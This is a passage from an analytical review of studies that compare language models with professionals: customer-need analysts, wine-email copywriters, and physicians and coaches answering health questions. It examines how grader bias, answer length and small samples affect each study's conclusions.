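The team also compared coverage, because a well-worded list can still leave out important needs. The fine-tuned model processed all 14,341 sentences from the wood-stain reviews. The analysts had read 1,000, which software had selected for variety, because reading more would have cost the client too much. After analysts removed duplicates, the model's list contained 154 needs and the original human list contained 103. Experienced analysts then merged the lists into 117 distinct needs without knowing which list each had come from, and sorted these into 30 secondary groups and eight primary ones.

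The model found needs in all eight primary groups and all 30 secondary groups, while the analysts found needs in seven of the primary groups and 24 of the secondary groups. The analysts missed the primary group for products that make wood easier to maintain. Of the 117 distinct needs, the model found 99 and the analysts found 57. This implies that both found 39 of the needs, only the model found 60, and only the analysts found 18.

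Much of this lead may come from the model processing 14 times as much text. That is an advantage in practice, since the model needs only about half a second per sentence, but it doesn't show that the model would find more in the same material. The perfect score also depends on the analysts having built the groups from the two lists, so a kind of need missing from both lists could not lower either one's score.

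A project for the Product Development and Management Association, a professional body, made a more equal comparison because the model and the analysts both worked from interviews with 20 current and potential members. A fine-tuned version of another open model, Qwen, again covered every primary and secondary group, and it found 80% of the 143 detailed needs on the merged list. The research firm considered the missing 20% unimportant for its recommendations, but its assessment was not blinded.

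### When the judges share the model's training

Applied Marketing Science supplied the training examples, the human work for comparison and the judges. The firm is best placed to judge whether a model can do this job to the firm's satisfaction. Untrained raters could easily mistake a fluent paraphrase for a customer need.

The arrangement gives weaker support to the broader claim that the model identifies customer needs as well as professionals do. The judges had learned the same conventions that the model had trained on, and may have rated its output more highly for following them. For example, 34% of the training examples included a clarification in brackets, and the model learned to add them too, including "(e.g., it turns pink and is visible)" in its wood-stain need. This firm's analysts may find that detail helpfully precise, but analysts from another firm may consider it a mannerism.

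Blinding does not remove this advantage, because it hides who wrote a statement but not the house style. The model may even follow that style more consistently than the analysts it learned from. The judges rejected 19% of their own colleagues' statements as not being proper customer needs, and a model trained on many analysts' work can learn the pattern they share without repeating each person's mistakes.

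Further tests suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the model a way of rewriting text. Because analysts' time was expensive, the team trained a small classifier to imitate the judges' verdicts and used it to score many more versions of the model. Gains levelled off at about 600 training examples, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 14 billion. When the team gave the fine-tuned Vicuna the closing line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, it produced "a better rest". When they asked how many needs make up a third of 24, it returned "Able to prioritize the most important customer needs", while the untuned model gave the correct answer, eight.

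The classifier also scored statements produced with better prompts, including one that combined detailed instructions with ten examples. These statements did well on detail and faithfulness but still fell short on whether they qualified as customer needs. This criterion is the one most closely tied to the profession's conventions, and ten examples were plausibly too few to convey them. The result does not rule out that a newer model could learn them from a longer prompt.

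Judges from outside Applied Marketing Science would make the result more general, although independent ones may be hard to find. The firm trains other companies in the method, and one of its principals taught its definition of a need at the Maryland Product Symposium (2024). The firm also presents Griffin and Hauser's 1993 paper and the new model as stages in the development of its method, and Hauser is an author of both. A better check would be to give product designers the two unlabeled lists and see which leads to products that customers prefer. The professional association changed its events and cut back on jargon after the project, but it had needs from both the analysts and the model, so the changes don't show which list was more useful.

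### Three trials at a wine retailer

Wine Access sells wine online and sends its roughly 27,000 subscribers two emails a day, each promoting a single wine. Three salaried writers spend about three hours on each email of 200 to 600 words, working from facts such as the wine's vintage, region and taste. Dubé and Xu ran three two-week trials there. Dubé's faculty page at Chicago Booth lists the resulting working paper as *Large Language Models and Creative Content Design*.

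According to its public registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing* (Dube and Xu, 2023), the first trial used a random number generator to assign each customer to one of four groups for the whole two weeks. Three groups of 9,000 received emails written by the writers, by the model, or by the model and then edited by people. The fourth group, of 500 customers, received no newsletter. Every group had an independent fact-checker, so even the "AI" emails had some human supervision. Chicago Booth Review describes a group without emails in all three trials, but only the first trial's registration includes one.

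The first two trials, in January and autumn 2024, used a fine-tuned model. In *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, Dubé (2025) recalls that ChatGPT without further training was "terrible" at the task in December 2023, producing clichés, poor grammar and invented facts. The researchers therefore collected five years of the writers' highest-earning newsletters, along with the facts the writers had worked from. This yielded too few examples, so they had GPT-4 produce synthetic ones and fine-tuned an open model of the Mistral family on both. Choosing newsletters by revenue gave the model the writers' most successful work, but a newsletter can also earn a lot because the wine is famous or cheap.

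For the third trial, in February and March 2025, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. One of its emails began, "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention." The human writers opened theirs by calling a Syrah one of the West Coast's "must-have red wines". Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* illustrates the trial of the fine-tuned model, in which the AI emails also tended to be shorter and brought readers to the "Buy Now" button sooner.

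Customers did not know they were taking part in a comparison, so they had no reason to look for signs of AI. Neither they nor uninvolved employees complained or asked about the emails. Some customers may still have noticed a change, since a customer who finds an email odd is more likely to delete it than to write to the company.

### Measured sales and projected profit

The researchers measured purchases, bottles sold, revenue and gross profit, which is what remains of revenue after the cost of the goods. In the first trial, the emails roughly doubled purchases compared with sending none, and the difference between the writers' emails and the fine-tuned model's was not statistically significant. Dubé then projected the two-week results to a full year:

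| Trial | AI system | Yearly gross profit, AI minus writers | Assumed yearly saving on writers | Projected net gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Fine-tuned model | −$196,000 | $374,000 | $178,000 |
| September–October 2024 | Fine-tuned model | −$254,000 | $374,000 | $120,000 |
| February–March 2025 | Prompted Claude | +$278,000 | $374,500 | About $652,000 |

The projected gains in the first two trials come entirely from saved salaries. In both trials, the fine-tuned model's emails earned slightly less than the writers', so the company gains only if it dismisses all three writers, who cost $125,000 each, and pays about $1,000 a year for the AI. Chicago Booth Review reports lower savings, about 90% of the writers' cost with the fine-tuned model and 83% with Claude. With 90% savings, the net gain in the second trial falls from $120,000 to about $83,000.

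The underlying differences per customer are small. Dube and Xu (2024), in *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study*, calculated that the writers would be worth keeping only if their emails earned at least $0.53 more per customer every two weeks. This matches the assumed saving spread over a year:

$374,000 / (27,000 customers × 26 two-week periods) ≈ $0.53

Converted in the same way, the fine-tuned model trailed the writers by about 28 cents in the first trial and 36 cents in the second, and Claude led them by about 40 cents. Wine orders vary far more than this, because most people buy nothing on a given day and a few buy a case. If the standard deviation of profit per customer over two weeks is $20, then with 8,000 customers in each group, the standard error of the difference is $20 × √(2/8,000), or about 32 cents. The 95% interval would extend about 62 cents either way, so any of the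 three differences could have the opposite sign.

The threshold of 53 cents is still a sensible way to frame the decision, because it is how much worse the AI emails could do before the company lost money by using them. It would be more convincing if the researchers had registered it before sending any emails. They filed the second registration on October 11, 2024, eleven days after the trial had started. *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025), the third registration, was also filed late, ten days after that study started.

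Claude's result is the most favourable to AI. Chicago Booth Review reports that Claude's lead over the writers in gross profit on the wines in the newsletters was statistically significant, with projections of roughly $5.5 million a year for Claude and $5 million for the writers. That difference of about $500,000 is larger than the $278,000 Dubé projected. If the smaller figure includes other wines, some customers may have bought the featured bottle instead of another wine, and the company gained less than sales of that bottle suggest.

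The results for the edited emails are another reason for caution. The researchers had expected these emails to do best, but they earned the least gross profit of the three kinds in the first trial and the most in the second and third. After the first trial, the marketing team replaced the writers as editors. The difference might be due to this change or to chance.

Each trial also tested emails for only about 28 wines, two a day for two weeks, and all the customers in a group received the same text about each wine. As with the five pairs in the *New York Times* quiz, a large audience doesn't make up for so few texts. One memorable email about an expensive bottle could account for much of a difference that the projection then multiplies by 26.

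The trials also don't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning. Claude was a newer and more capable model than the one the researchers fine-tuned, and it was tested in a different season with different wines. In the fiction experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o reversed the experts' preference, but nobody at Wine Access compared the same model with and without fine-tuning.

### What a purchase reveals

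Buying a bottle of wine is better evidence of what people want than ticking a box, because it costs money. Survey participants are paid to read advertisements, and choosing the one they like costs them nothing. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, for example, 400 people chose between advertisements that a model or human experts had tailored to personality traits. They split 51.1% to 48.9% in the model's favour, a difference that chance could easily produce. The advertisements were about equally appealing to people who had to look at them, but we can't tell from this result which would have caught a busy person's attention or whether either would have sold anything.

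Sales also reflect the people who ignore the email, who matter as much in a newsletter as those who read it. But a purchase depends on the wine, the price, the critic's score, payday, and whether the customer's cellar is already full, as well as the writing. Random assignment spreads differences between customers evenly across the groups. If every group receives the same offers at the same time, price and season can't favour one side either. These factors still add noise, which can hide a modest difference in writing quality.

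The equal sales in the first trial could mean that the model writes as well as the staff, or that the writing matters little once customers have seen the wine, the score and the price. The group without emails shows only that sending an email increases sales. A group that received just the basic facts and a button to buy would have shown how much the prose contributes. Claude's better sales suggest that presentation matters, but a more prominent price or an earlier button could explain them as well as better sentences could.

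Sales also reflect how persuasive a description is, which can differ from how enjoyable or accurate it is. A customer may enjoy the writers' story about a vineyard and still order from the email that opens with a bargain. An exaggerated description may sell a wine that then disappoints the customer. The fact-checkers at Wine Access reduced that risk, but two weeks is too short to see whether disappointed customers stop ordering or leave the mailing list.

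Larger field experiments show why it helps to track more than one outcome, although they tested the use of AI and did not compare it with professional writers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform, in which AI tools increased the share of visitors who bought something but did not change the value of their baskets. In *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025), more than a million customers of a video game company received emails that AI had revised, co-written with people or personalised. AI revision raised open rates by up to 22% and clicks by up to 20%, but the effects on customer retention varied.

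## Health answers from fine-tuned models: Med-PaLM 2 and the sleep and fitness coach PH-LLM

Someone who follows bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad, so researchers at Google had physicians grade health answers separately on several qualities, including accuracy, completeness and risk of harm. They did this first with Med-PaLM and then with its successor, Med-PaLM 2. Another Google team used a similar method for PH-LLM, which gives advice on sleep and fitness based on data from wearable devices.

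### Where the design began

The original experiment, in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), used 140 health questions from the public, mostly ones people type into search engines, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" A panel of clinicians wrote one set of answers, and Google's models generated two more. One of nine other clinicians, from the United States, Britain and India, graded each answer without knowing its source. Five lay raters, all based in India, judged whether each answer was helpful and addressed the intent of the question.

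Med-PaLM falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Its developers started from Flan-PaLM, which Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of numbers placed in front of every input.

The extra training raised the share of answers that matched scientific consensus from 61.9% to 92.6%, close to the clinicians' 92.9%. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content, compared with 16.1% before the extra training and 1.4% for the clinicians. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM had learned to give more detailed answers, which leave out less but can contain more mistakes.

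The lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians'. They judged that 94.4% of Med-PaLM's answers and 95.9% of the clinicians' addressed the intent of the question, a gap too small to mean much with 140 questions. Neither rating measured whether the answers were correct, which lay raters probably could not have judged.

### How Google trained Med-PaLM 2

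For Med-PaLM 2, Google moved to a stronger base model, PaLM 2, and fine-tuned the model itself. The training data, as Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, consisted almost entirely of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Training set | Kind of question | Examples | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
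| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | Common health searches | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | Questions sent to a medical library | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | Questions about medicines | 9 | 3.5% |

Only 64 of Med-PaLM 2's fine-tuning examples were long answers for the public, but they made up a quarter of the training mix. Each HealthSearchQA example had about 1,900 times the weight of a MedMCQA example (17.6% / 45 against 37.5% / 182,822). The model's ability to write for patients therefore came from these few examples and whatever PaLM 2 could already do.

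It is unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to Med-PaLM 2's performance. The study mainly compares it with Med-PaLM, which had an older base model and a lighter form of training, so either difference could explain an improvement. The team does not report testing long answers from the same model with and without fine-tuning. The closest substitute is a comparison with GPT-4, which had no special medical training. In the journal version of the study, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated the two models about equally on most measures across 140 questions, but judged Med-PaLM 2 less likely to cause harm.

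### Nine comparisons with physicians

The main test used 1,066 consumer questions from the same sources as the original 140. For each question, a physician saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from Med-PaLM 2 and one from another physician. The grader chose the better answer or declared a tie on each of nine qualities, which the researchers call axes. The graders came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, Britain and India. Three of them had written answers for the earlier study, but nobody graded their own answers. A display fault removed eight questions, leaving 1,058.

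Some of the original questions were about which answer was worse, for example which one omitted more. The table reverses the results for these questions so that a higher number is always better.

| Quality | Model better | Physician better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Shows understanding of the question | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Recalls relevant knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
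| Reasons well | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Omits less important information | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Less severe possible harm | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| Less likely to cause harm | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Less demographic bias | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Less inaccurate or irrelevant content | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |

The model led on eight of the nine qualities, and the physicians led only on leaving out incorrect or irrelevant material. The eight leads are not independent, because an answer that covers more will usually recall more facts, show more reasoning and omit less. The lead on demographic bias is also slight, since it rests on about 45 pairs that favoured the model and 14 that favoured the physician.

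On the original 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters (roughly 130 words), more than twice the physicians' median of about 338 characters (roughly 55 words). Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model, as it seems to have done in other comparisons. Length may also explain the one quality on which physicians were rated higher, because a patient reading a longer answer in full could encounter more errors even if the model made no more errors per sentence.

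### What the physicians were asked to write

The physicians had no time limit and could consult reference material, so in some ways their conditions were easier than those of a doctor answering messages between appointments. They were told to write useful answers for a layperson of average reading comprehension.

The physicians received little other guidance. The questions came without a patient, clinic or other setting, and the published account mentions no target length or round of revision. The physicians also saw no examples of answers that graders would consider good or bad. The model had been trained on 64 examples of the kind of answer wanted, while each physician had to guess how much to say.

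A doctor asked about blood in phlegm might reasonably write two sentences telling the person to get it checked. Graders would then compare those two sentences with the model's paragraph on possible causes and warning signs, and one of their nine questions was which answer omitted more. The doctor may have known everything in the longer answer and judged that the reader didn't need it. A fairer test of knowledge would give doctors and the model the same instructions and word limit. A test of which answer serves patients better should leave the lengths as they are but have patients do some of the judging.

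The physicians also wrote only one answer per question. Singhal and colleagues point out that a single answer shows little of the range that different physicians, or the same physician on another day, might give.

### When graders saw one answer at a time

Med-PaLM 2's clear lead disappeared when physicians graded each answer on its own. On the original 140 questions, they judged that 91.7% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 92.1% of physician-written answers were in line with consensus, and that 88.1% and 87.1%, respectively, had no important omissions. None of the differences between the model and the physicians was statistically significant. The largest was in inaccurate or irrelevant content, which was absent from 90.0% of the model's answers and 97.1% of the physicians' (p = 0.076).

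The two sets of results are compatible because most answers from both sources were acceptable, and when graders had to choose, they usually preferred the fuller one. For example, when they graded answers one by one, they rated the likelihood of harm as low for 97.1% of the physicians' answers and 95.5% of the model's. When they compared answers in pairs, they considered the physician's answer more likely to cause harm than the model's in 44.5% of pairs. In most pairs, they were probably choosing between two answers that they would have called safe, and may have marked down the shorter one for leaving out a warning.

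Agreement between the graders is hard to assess. On the single ratings, the team reports a kappa above 0.8 for ten of the 12 questions, which they call very good. But they used Randolph's version of kappa, which assumes that every option is equally likely by chance. If two graders each approve 95% of answers at random, without reading them, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers. Ordinary kappa subtracts all of that chance agreement and comes out at 0. With two options, Randolph's version gives (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81. The team chose Randolph's version because ordinary kappa is unstable when nearly every answer passes, but a high value here is weak evidence that the graders would pick out the same bad answers.

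Only one physician judged each of the 1,066 pairs, so agreement between physicians is unknown. Some disagreement would not overturn the large leads on consensus and knowledge, but it matters more for smaller differences, such as the one on bias.

### Difficult questions and lay readers

The team also wrote 240 adversarial questions to draw out harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, drug use, medical misinformation and unequal access to care. Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as having a low likelihood of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. 76.9% of Med-PaLM 2's answers matched consensus, well below its 91.7% on ordinary questions. The detailed results compare only the two models, so they don't show whether physicians would have found these questions equally hard.

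Six lay raters, again all based in India and without medical training, judged both models' answers to the original 140 questions. They rated 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's, and found that 89.3% directly addressed the intent of the question, compared with 73.6%. In the first study, lay raters had found the clinicians' answers more helpful than Med-PaLM's. The Med-PaLM 2 study reports no lay comparison between Med-PaLM 2 and clinicians, so the finding that the model answered the public's questions better than physicians did is based only on other physicians' ratings.

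### Questions from the bedside

The journal version added a small pilot with harder questions and stronger competition. Between 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford Medicine had sent questions from patient care to a consultation service, which answered them by analysing patient records. Three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 chose 20 of these questions. For every question, a specialist in the relevant field and a generalist physician each wrote an answer, with no time limit and any references they liked.

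The model also worked with search software, which prompted it to draft an answer, split the draft into separate claims and write search queries to check them. The software then retrieved studies and websites through Google, had each document summarised, and gave the model the summaries to write a final answer from. It withheld the first draft at this stage so that the model would not repeat its earlier mistakes. The results therefore reflect both the fine-tuning and the search system.

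One specialist and 11 generalists ranked the three unlabelled answers to each question by usefulness. Both groups preferred the specialists' answers over the model's about 60% of the time. The specialists preferred the model's answers over the generalists' answers 65% of the time, while the generalists rated the two about equally.

The 65% in the paper's abstract is 13 choices out of 20, with one specialist judging each question. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 86%, so the specialists may have had no preference. Specialists also judged 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 of the 20 by generalists and 18 of the 20 by specialists. Singhal and colleagues conclude that physicians saw the model's answers as equally safe, but 20 questions are too few to rule out a serious difference.

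The pilot is more useful for its design. It used questions that doctors had needed answered, and it separated generalists from specialists, whom the consumer study had grouped together. "Better than a physician" could mean better than a generalist working outside their field, which is much easier to achieve than being better than the specialist to whom they would refer the patient.

### Training a sleep and fitness coach

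PH-LLM (Personal Health Large Language Model) allows a cleaner test of fine-tuning because its developers also graded the model they started from. In *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini Ultra 1.0 to interpret about a month of data from a wearable device and give advice. A sleep case had three parts: what stands out in the data, what might be causing it and what the person should do. A fitness case covered recent training, sleep and measures such as resting heart rate, and ended with a 1-to-5 score for how ready the person was to exercise that day.

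Six sleep specialists and seven fitness professionals, mostly with backgrounds in athletic training, prepared 857 cases. For the 757 cases used to develop PH-LLM, Gemini wrote first drafts, and the experts corrected or rewrote them as needed. The experts wrote answers from scratch only for the remaining 100 cases, 50 in each field, which the team kept for the final test. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe PH-LLM as relying on case studies written by experts, in contrast to later systems that use machine-generated training data.

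In that test, experts rated three answers to each case on 15 questions, using a scale of 1 to 5. One answer came from an expert, one from untuned Gemini and one from PH-LLM. In sleep, the experts' answers averaged 4.75, PH-LLM's 4.61 and Gemini's 4.51, so fine-tuning closed about two fifths of the gap between Gemini and the experts. In fitness, neither model differed significantly from the experts, so there was no clear gap for fine-tuning to close.

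On sleep, PH-LLM did better than Gemini at describing the data and suggesting causes. Graders found that it referred to more of the important data and used more of the relevant medical knowledge, but its recommendations were no better than Gemini's. In interviews, the experts said that recommendations were the hardest part for them too, because the data did not show a person's job or family life. For example, advice to keep a regular bedtime suits most people but not shift workers. If experts give different recommendations for similar cases, a model has little consistent practice to learn from.

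Experts also outperformed PH-LLM on one part of the fitness cases, the analysis of recent training. Cosentino and colleagues report that PH-LLM did worse than untuned Gemini there too, and they suspect that some poor statements from the machine-written drafts remained in the training data. Experts who edit a plausible draft, rather than write their own, may leave in claims they would never have made themselves.

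Fine-tuning made almost no difference on multiple-choice exams. Gemini scored 77% in sleep medicine and 88% in fitness, and PH-LLM, its fine-tuned version, scored 79% and 88%. Both models outscored the small groups of experts who took the exams and averaged 76% and 71%. Gemini evidently had most of the textbook knowledge already, and fine-tuning mainly helped it apply that knowledge to one person's sleep data.

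The case-study averages are all near the top of the scale, and the differences between them are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Experts scored higher than PH-LLM in sleep, with a reported p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The test treats more than 2,600 ratings as independent, but they cover only 50 cases, so the evidence for the experts' lead is far weaker than the p-value suggests.

The abstract of the journal version, *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presents the result more favourably than the preprint's abstract. It mentions the improvement over Gemini in sleep but omits the preprint abstract's statement that the experts remained ahead. It also describes an evaluation "involving 857 real-world case studies", although the preprint's comparison with experts used only the 100 held-out cases.

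### Experts who train the model and then grade it

The same people edited PH-LLM's training examples, wrote the answers it was compared with and graded both sets of answers. No one graded their own answers, but that removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. There were only six sleep specialists, so each was judging the work of five colleagues.

The experts taught PH-LLM which measurements to mention and how to discuss them, then graded it on whether it mentioned the important ones. As in Timoshenko and colleagues' marketing study, this could favour the fine-tuned model over the untuned Gemini. The sleep specialists followed an established framework that covers routine, sleep quality, alertness, timing, efficiency and duration, and the researchers also put that framework into Gemini's prompt. This limits the advantage, but PH-LLM could still learn preferences that the framework doesn't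 state.

The grading could also favour the experts over both models. The graders had spent much of the project rewriting Gemini's drafts, so they were well placed to recognise its style. They also saw all three answers to a case, which made differences in style easier to spot. Cosentino and colleagues warn that graders might have identified the source and been biased by it, but they report no test of whether this happened. Even a modest preference for human writing could explain the experts' lead of 0.14 points in sleep.

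The PH-LLM team trained a smaller Gemini model on an early round of expert ratings to grade answers automatically. They used its grades, together with feedback from non-experts, to decide which versions of PH-LLM the experts should grade in full. The early round covered 50 expert-written cases in each field. These appear to be the held-out test cases, because the numbers match. If so, the researchers chose among versions of the model partly by their scores on those cases.

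It helps to use the same experts to prepare the training data and to write and grade the test answers, because they understand the task and few sleep specialists have practice reading a month of wristband data. But a team could divide its experts at the start, with one group preparing the training data and the other writing and grading the test answers. It could also add a few outside specialists to the grading panel.

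No users rated PH-LLM's advice in the comparison with experts, and the study did not test whether anyone slept better. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* describes a smaller project that did include consumers, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on a theory of how people change their habits in stages. Of 632 participants, 68% preferred the model's motivational messages to ones written by human experts when the messages matched their own stage. Two blinded behavioural scientists also preferred the model's messages, rating them 4.4 out of 5 for likely effectiveness, compared with 2.8 for the experts' messages. Both groups were judging how motivating a text message seemed, and neither measured whether people exercised more.

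### From overall impressions to checklists

Later work has replaced broad scales with specific criteria. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write a separate checklist for each one. A criterion might award points for advising emergency care or deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

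score = points earned, less penalties / maximum points available.

If an answer can earn at most 30 points, meets criteria worth 18 and loses 6 as a penalty, it scores (18 − 6) / 30 = 40%.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, and those who worked without AI scored far below the leading models of the time. Physicians who could start from answers by OpenAI's 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from answers by its April 2025 models did not. Physicians had written the checklists used for scoring, so the low scores do not show that physicians lacked the required knowledge. A doctor may know all ten points on a list and mention only the three that seem most urgent. As with Med-PaLM 2, the result depends heavily on how complete an answer should be, which a checklist sets in advance.

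Checklists make grading more consistent. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 17 users answer yes-or-no questions about each response from Google's newer health assistant, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was at least 0.68. Five clinicians separately compared health summaries without knowing which system had written them. They rated 65% of the assistant's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of the base model's, but a safety review found potential for mild harm in 15% and moderate to severe harm in 2%.

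The assistant combines several prompted copies of Gemini 2 with search and data-analysis tools, and its developers chose not to train a new model. These blinded comparisons were also with the base model rather than with professionals, so they show that the extra software improved the answers, but not whether a doctor or a coach would have done better.

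## Answers to patients' questions: an online forum and a bariatric clinic

In the Med-PaLM 2 study, the physicians wrote shorter answers than the model and had little guidance on what graders wanted. Both problems are larger in the best-known comparison of a chatbot with doctors, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It tested the public version of ChatGPT, without fine-tuning. Most of the studies that followed also used prompted models, though one tested a model that a medical center had fine-tuned on its own clinicians' messages. The studies of prompted models show how much a model's win rate depends on whose answers it competes with and who rates them, but they are not evidence about fine-tuning.

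### ChatGPT and the volunteers of r/AskDocs

Volunteers answer medical questions on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators verify the credentials of those who answer as physicians. Ayers and colleagues randomly drew 195 questions from October 2022, each with a physician's reply. In December, they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They deleted phrases that revealed which answer was the chatbot's, such as statements that it was an AI, and put the two answers in random order. Three health professionals from a team of five read each pair, chose the better answer, and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

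The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations (95% interval 75% to 82%). Its answers averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' answers. Counting the three judgements on each question as one widens the interval only to 73% to 84%, so these raters clearly preferred the chatbot. Criticism has focused on the use of these physicians' answers as the comparison.

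### Brief replies from unpaid doctors

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and a quarter had 17 words or fewer. One person asked about going blind after splashing bleach in an eye. The physician replied in three sentences that it sounded as if they would be fine, but they should flush the eye and could call poison control. Doctors on the forum write without pay to strangers whose records they cannot see, and nobody expects them to follow up.

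In their published letter *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) objected that the doctors had written in the style of a social network while the chatbot used its standard manner. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to respond like a Reddit user might have made the answers more comparable. In the original paper, Ayers and colleagues give two good reasons for using the forum: privacy rules prevented them from giving ChatGPT messages from real clinics, and they wanted public data that others could reuse. These reasons don't make the forum's replies a professional standard, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that forum exchanges may not reflect how doctors write to their own patients.

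A later analysis, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), supports the objection. Trained assistants coded the answers to 65 of the 195 questions without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 3 for how hurried the answers seemed, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. Twelve of the physicians' 195 replies also asked for more information. That may be the right thing for a doctor to do, but it looks like an incomplete answer when raters see only the first reply.

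When physicians put more effort into their answers, the result can reverse. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared the same generation of ChatGPT with the drug information service of Hannover Medical School in Germany. There, physicians and pharmacists draft each answer and a senior physician approves it, a process the team estimates takes 30 to 120 minutes. Three blinded physicians preferred the service's answers in 97% to 100% of 70 cases, although ChatGPT's were more than twice as long. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% to 17% of the service's. In one answer, ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

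Other things had changed besides the physicians' effort, however. The questions came from clinicians rather than the public, almost all concerned a particular patient, and the team entered them in German. The blinding also failed, as the raters correctly identified at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers, possibly because of the mistakes in them.

Other studies found results between these extremes. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations, which is consistent with no preference. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* used Chinese-language questions from autistic patients. Evaluators chose the physician's answer 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's, a Chinese chatbot, 18.3%. The chatbot, language and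 subject all varied between these studies, so nobody can attribute the different results to the physicians' effort alone.

Forum replies remain a weak comparator even when the models tested are newer. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with physician replies from Reddit. On nine of the ten qualities assessed, at least 45% of ratings of the physicians' replies were negative, so a model can beat these replies without being as good as a doctor at work. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional used a much stronger comparator. According to an abstract reproduced by Wizwand, physicians whose specialty matched each task wrote the comparison answers with unlimited time and web access.

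### Longer answers

ChatGPT's answers in the forum study averaged 211 words, four times the physicians' average. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computer scientist Mirella Lapata objected that without a control for length, nobody could tell whether raters had judged style or content. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, said that length and style had surely made the source obvious. Ayers and colleagues report no test of whether their raters could guess the source.

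The researchers checked whether raters still preferred the chatbot when physicians wrote longer replies. Raters preferred it in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The chatbot's overall lead therefore shrinks by more than half in the longest quarter but does not vanish. However, that quarter starts at only 62 words, so this check does not compare answers of equal length. It also uses only about 49 questions. If the three judgements on each question count as one, the interval around 62.0% runs from about 48% to 76%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

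The check also can't separate length from effort. A physician who writes 150 words has probably thought longer about the question than one who writes 15, and may have given better advice. The decline in the chatbot's lead could reflect the length of the physicians' answers or the effort behind them.

A more direct test is to limit the chatbot's length. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and told three chatbots to keep to about 125 words, the physicians' average. Six cancer and palliative care specialists, working in two teams of three, rated the answers:

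| Source | Average words | Quality | Medical accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.62 |

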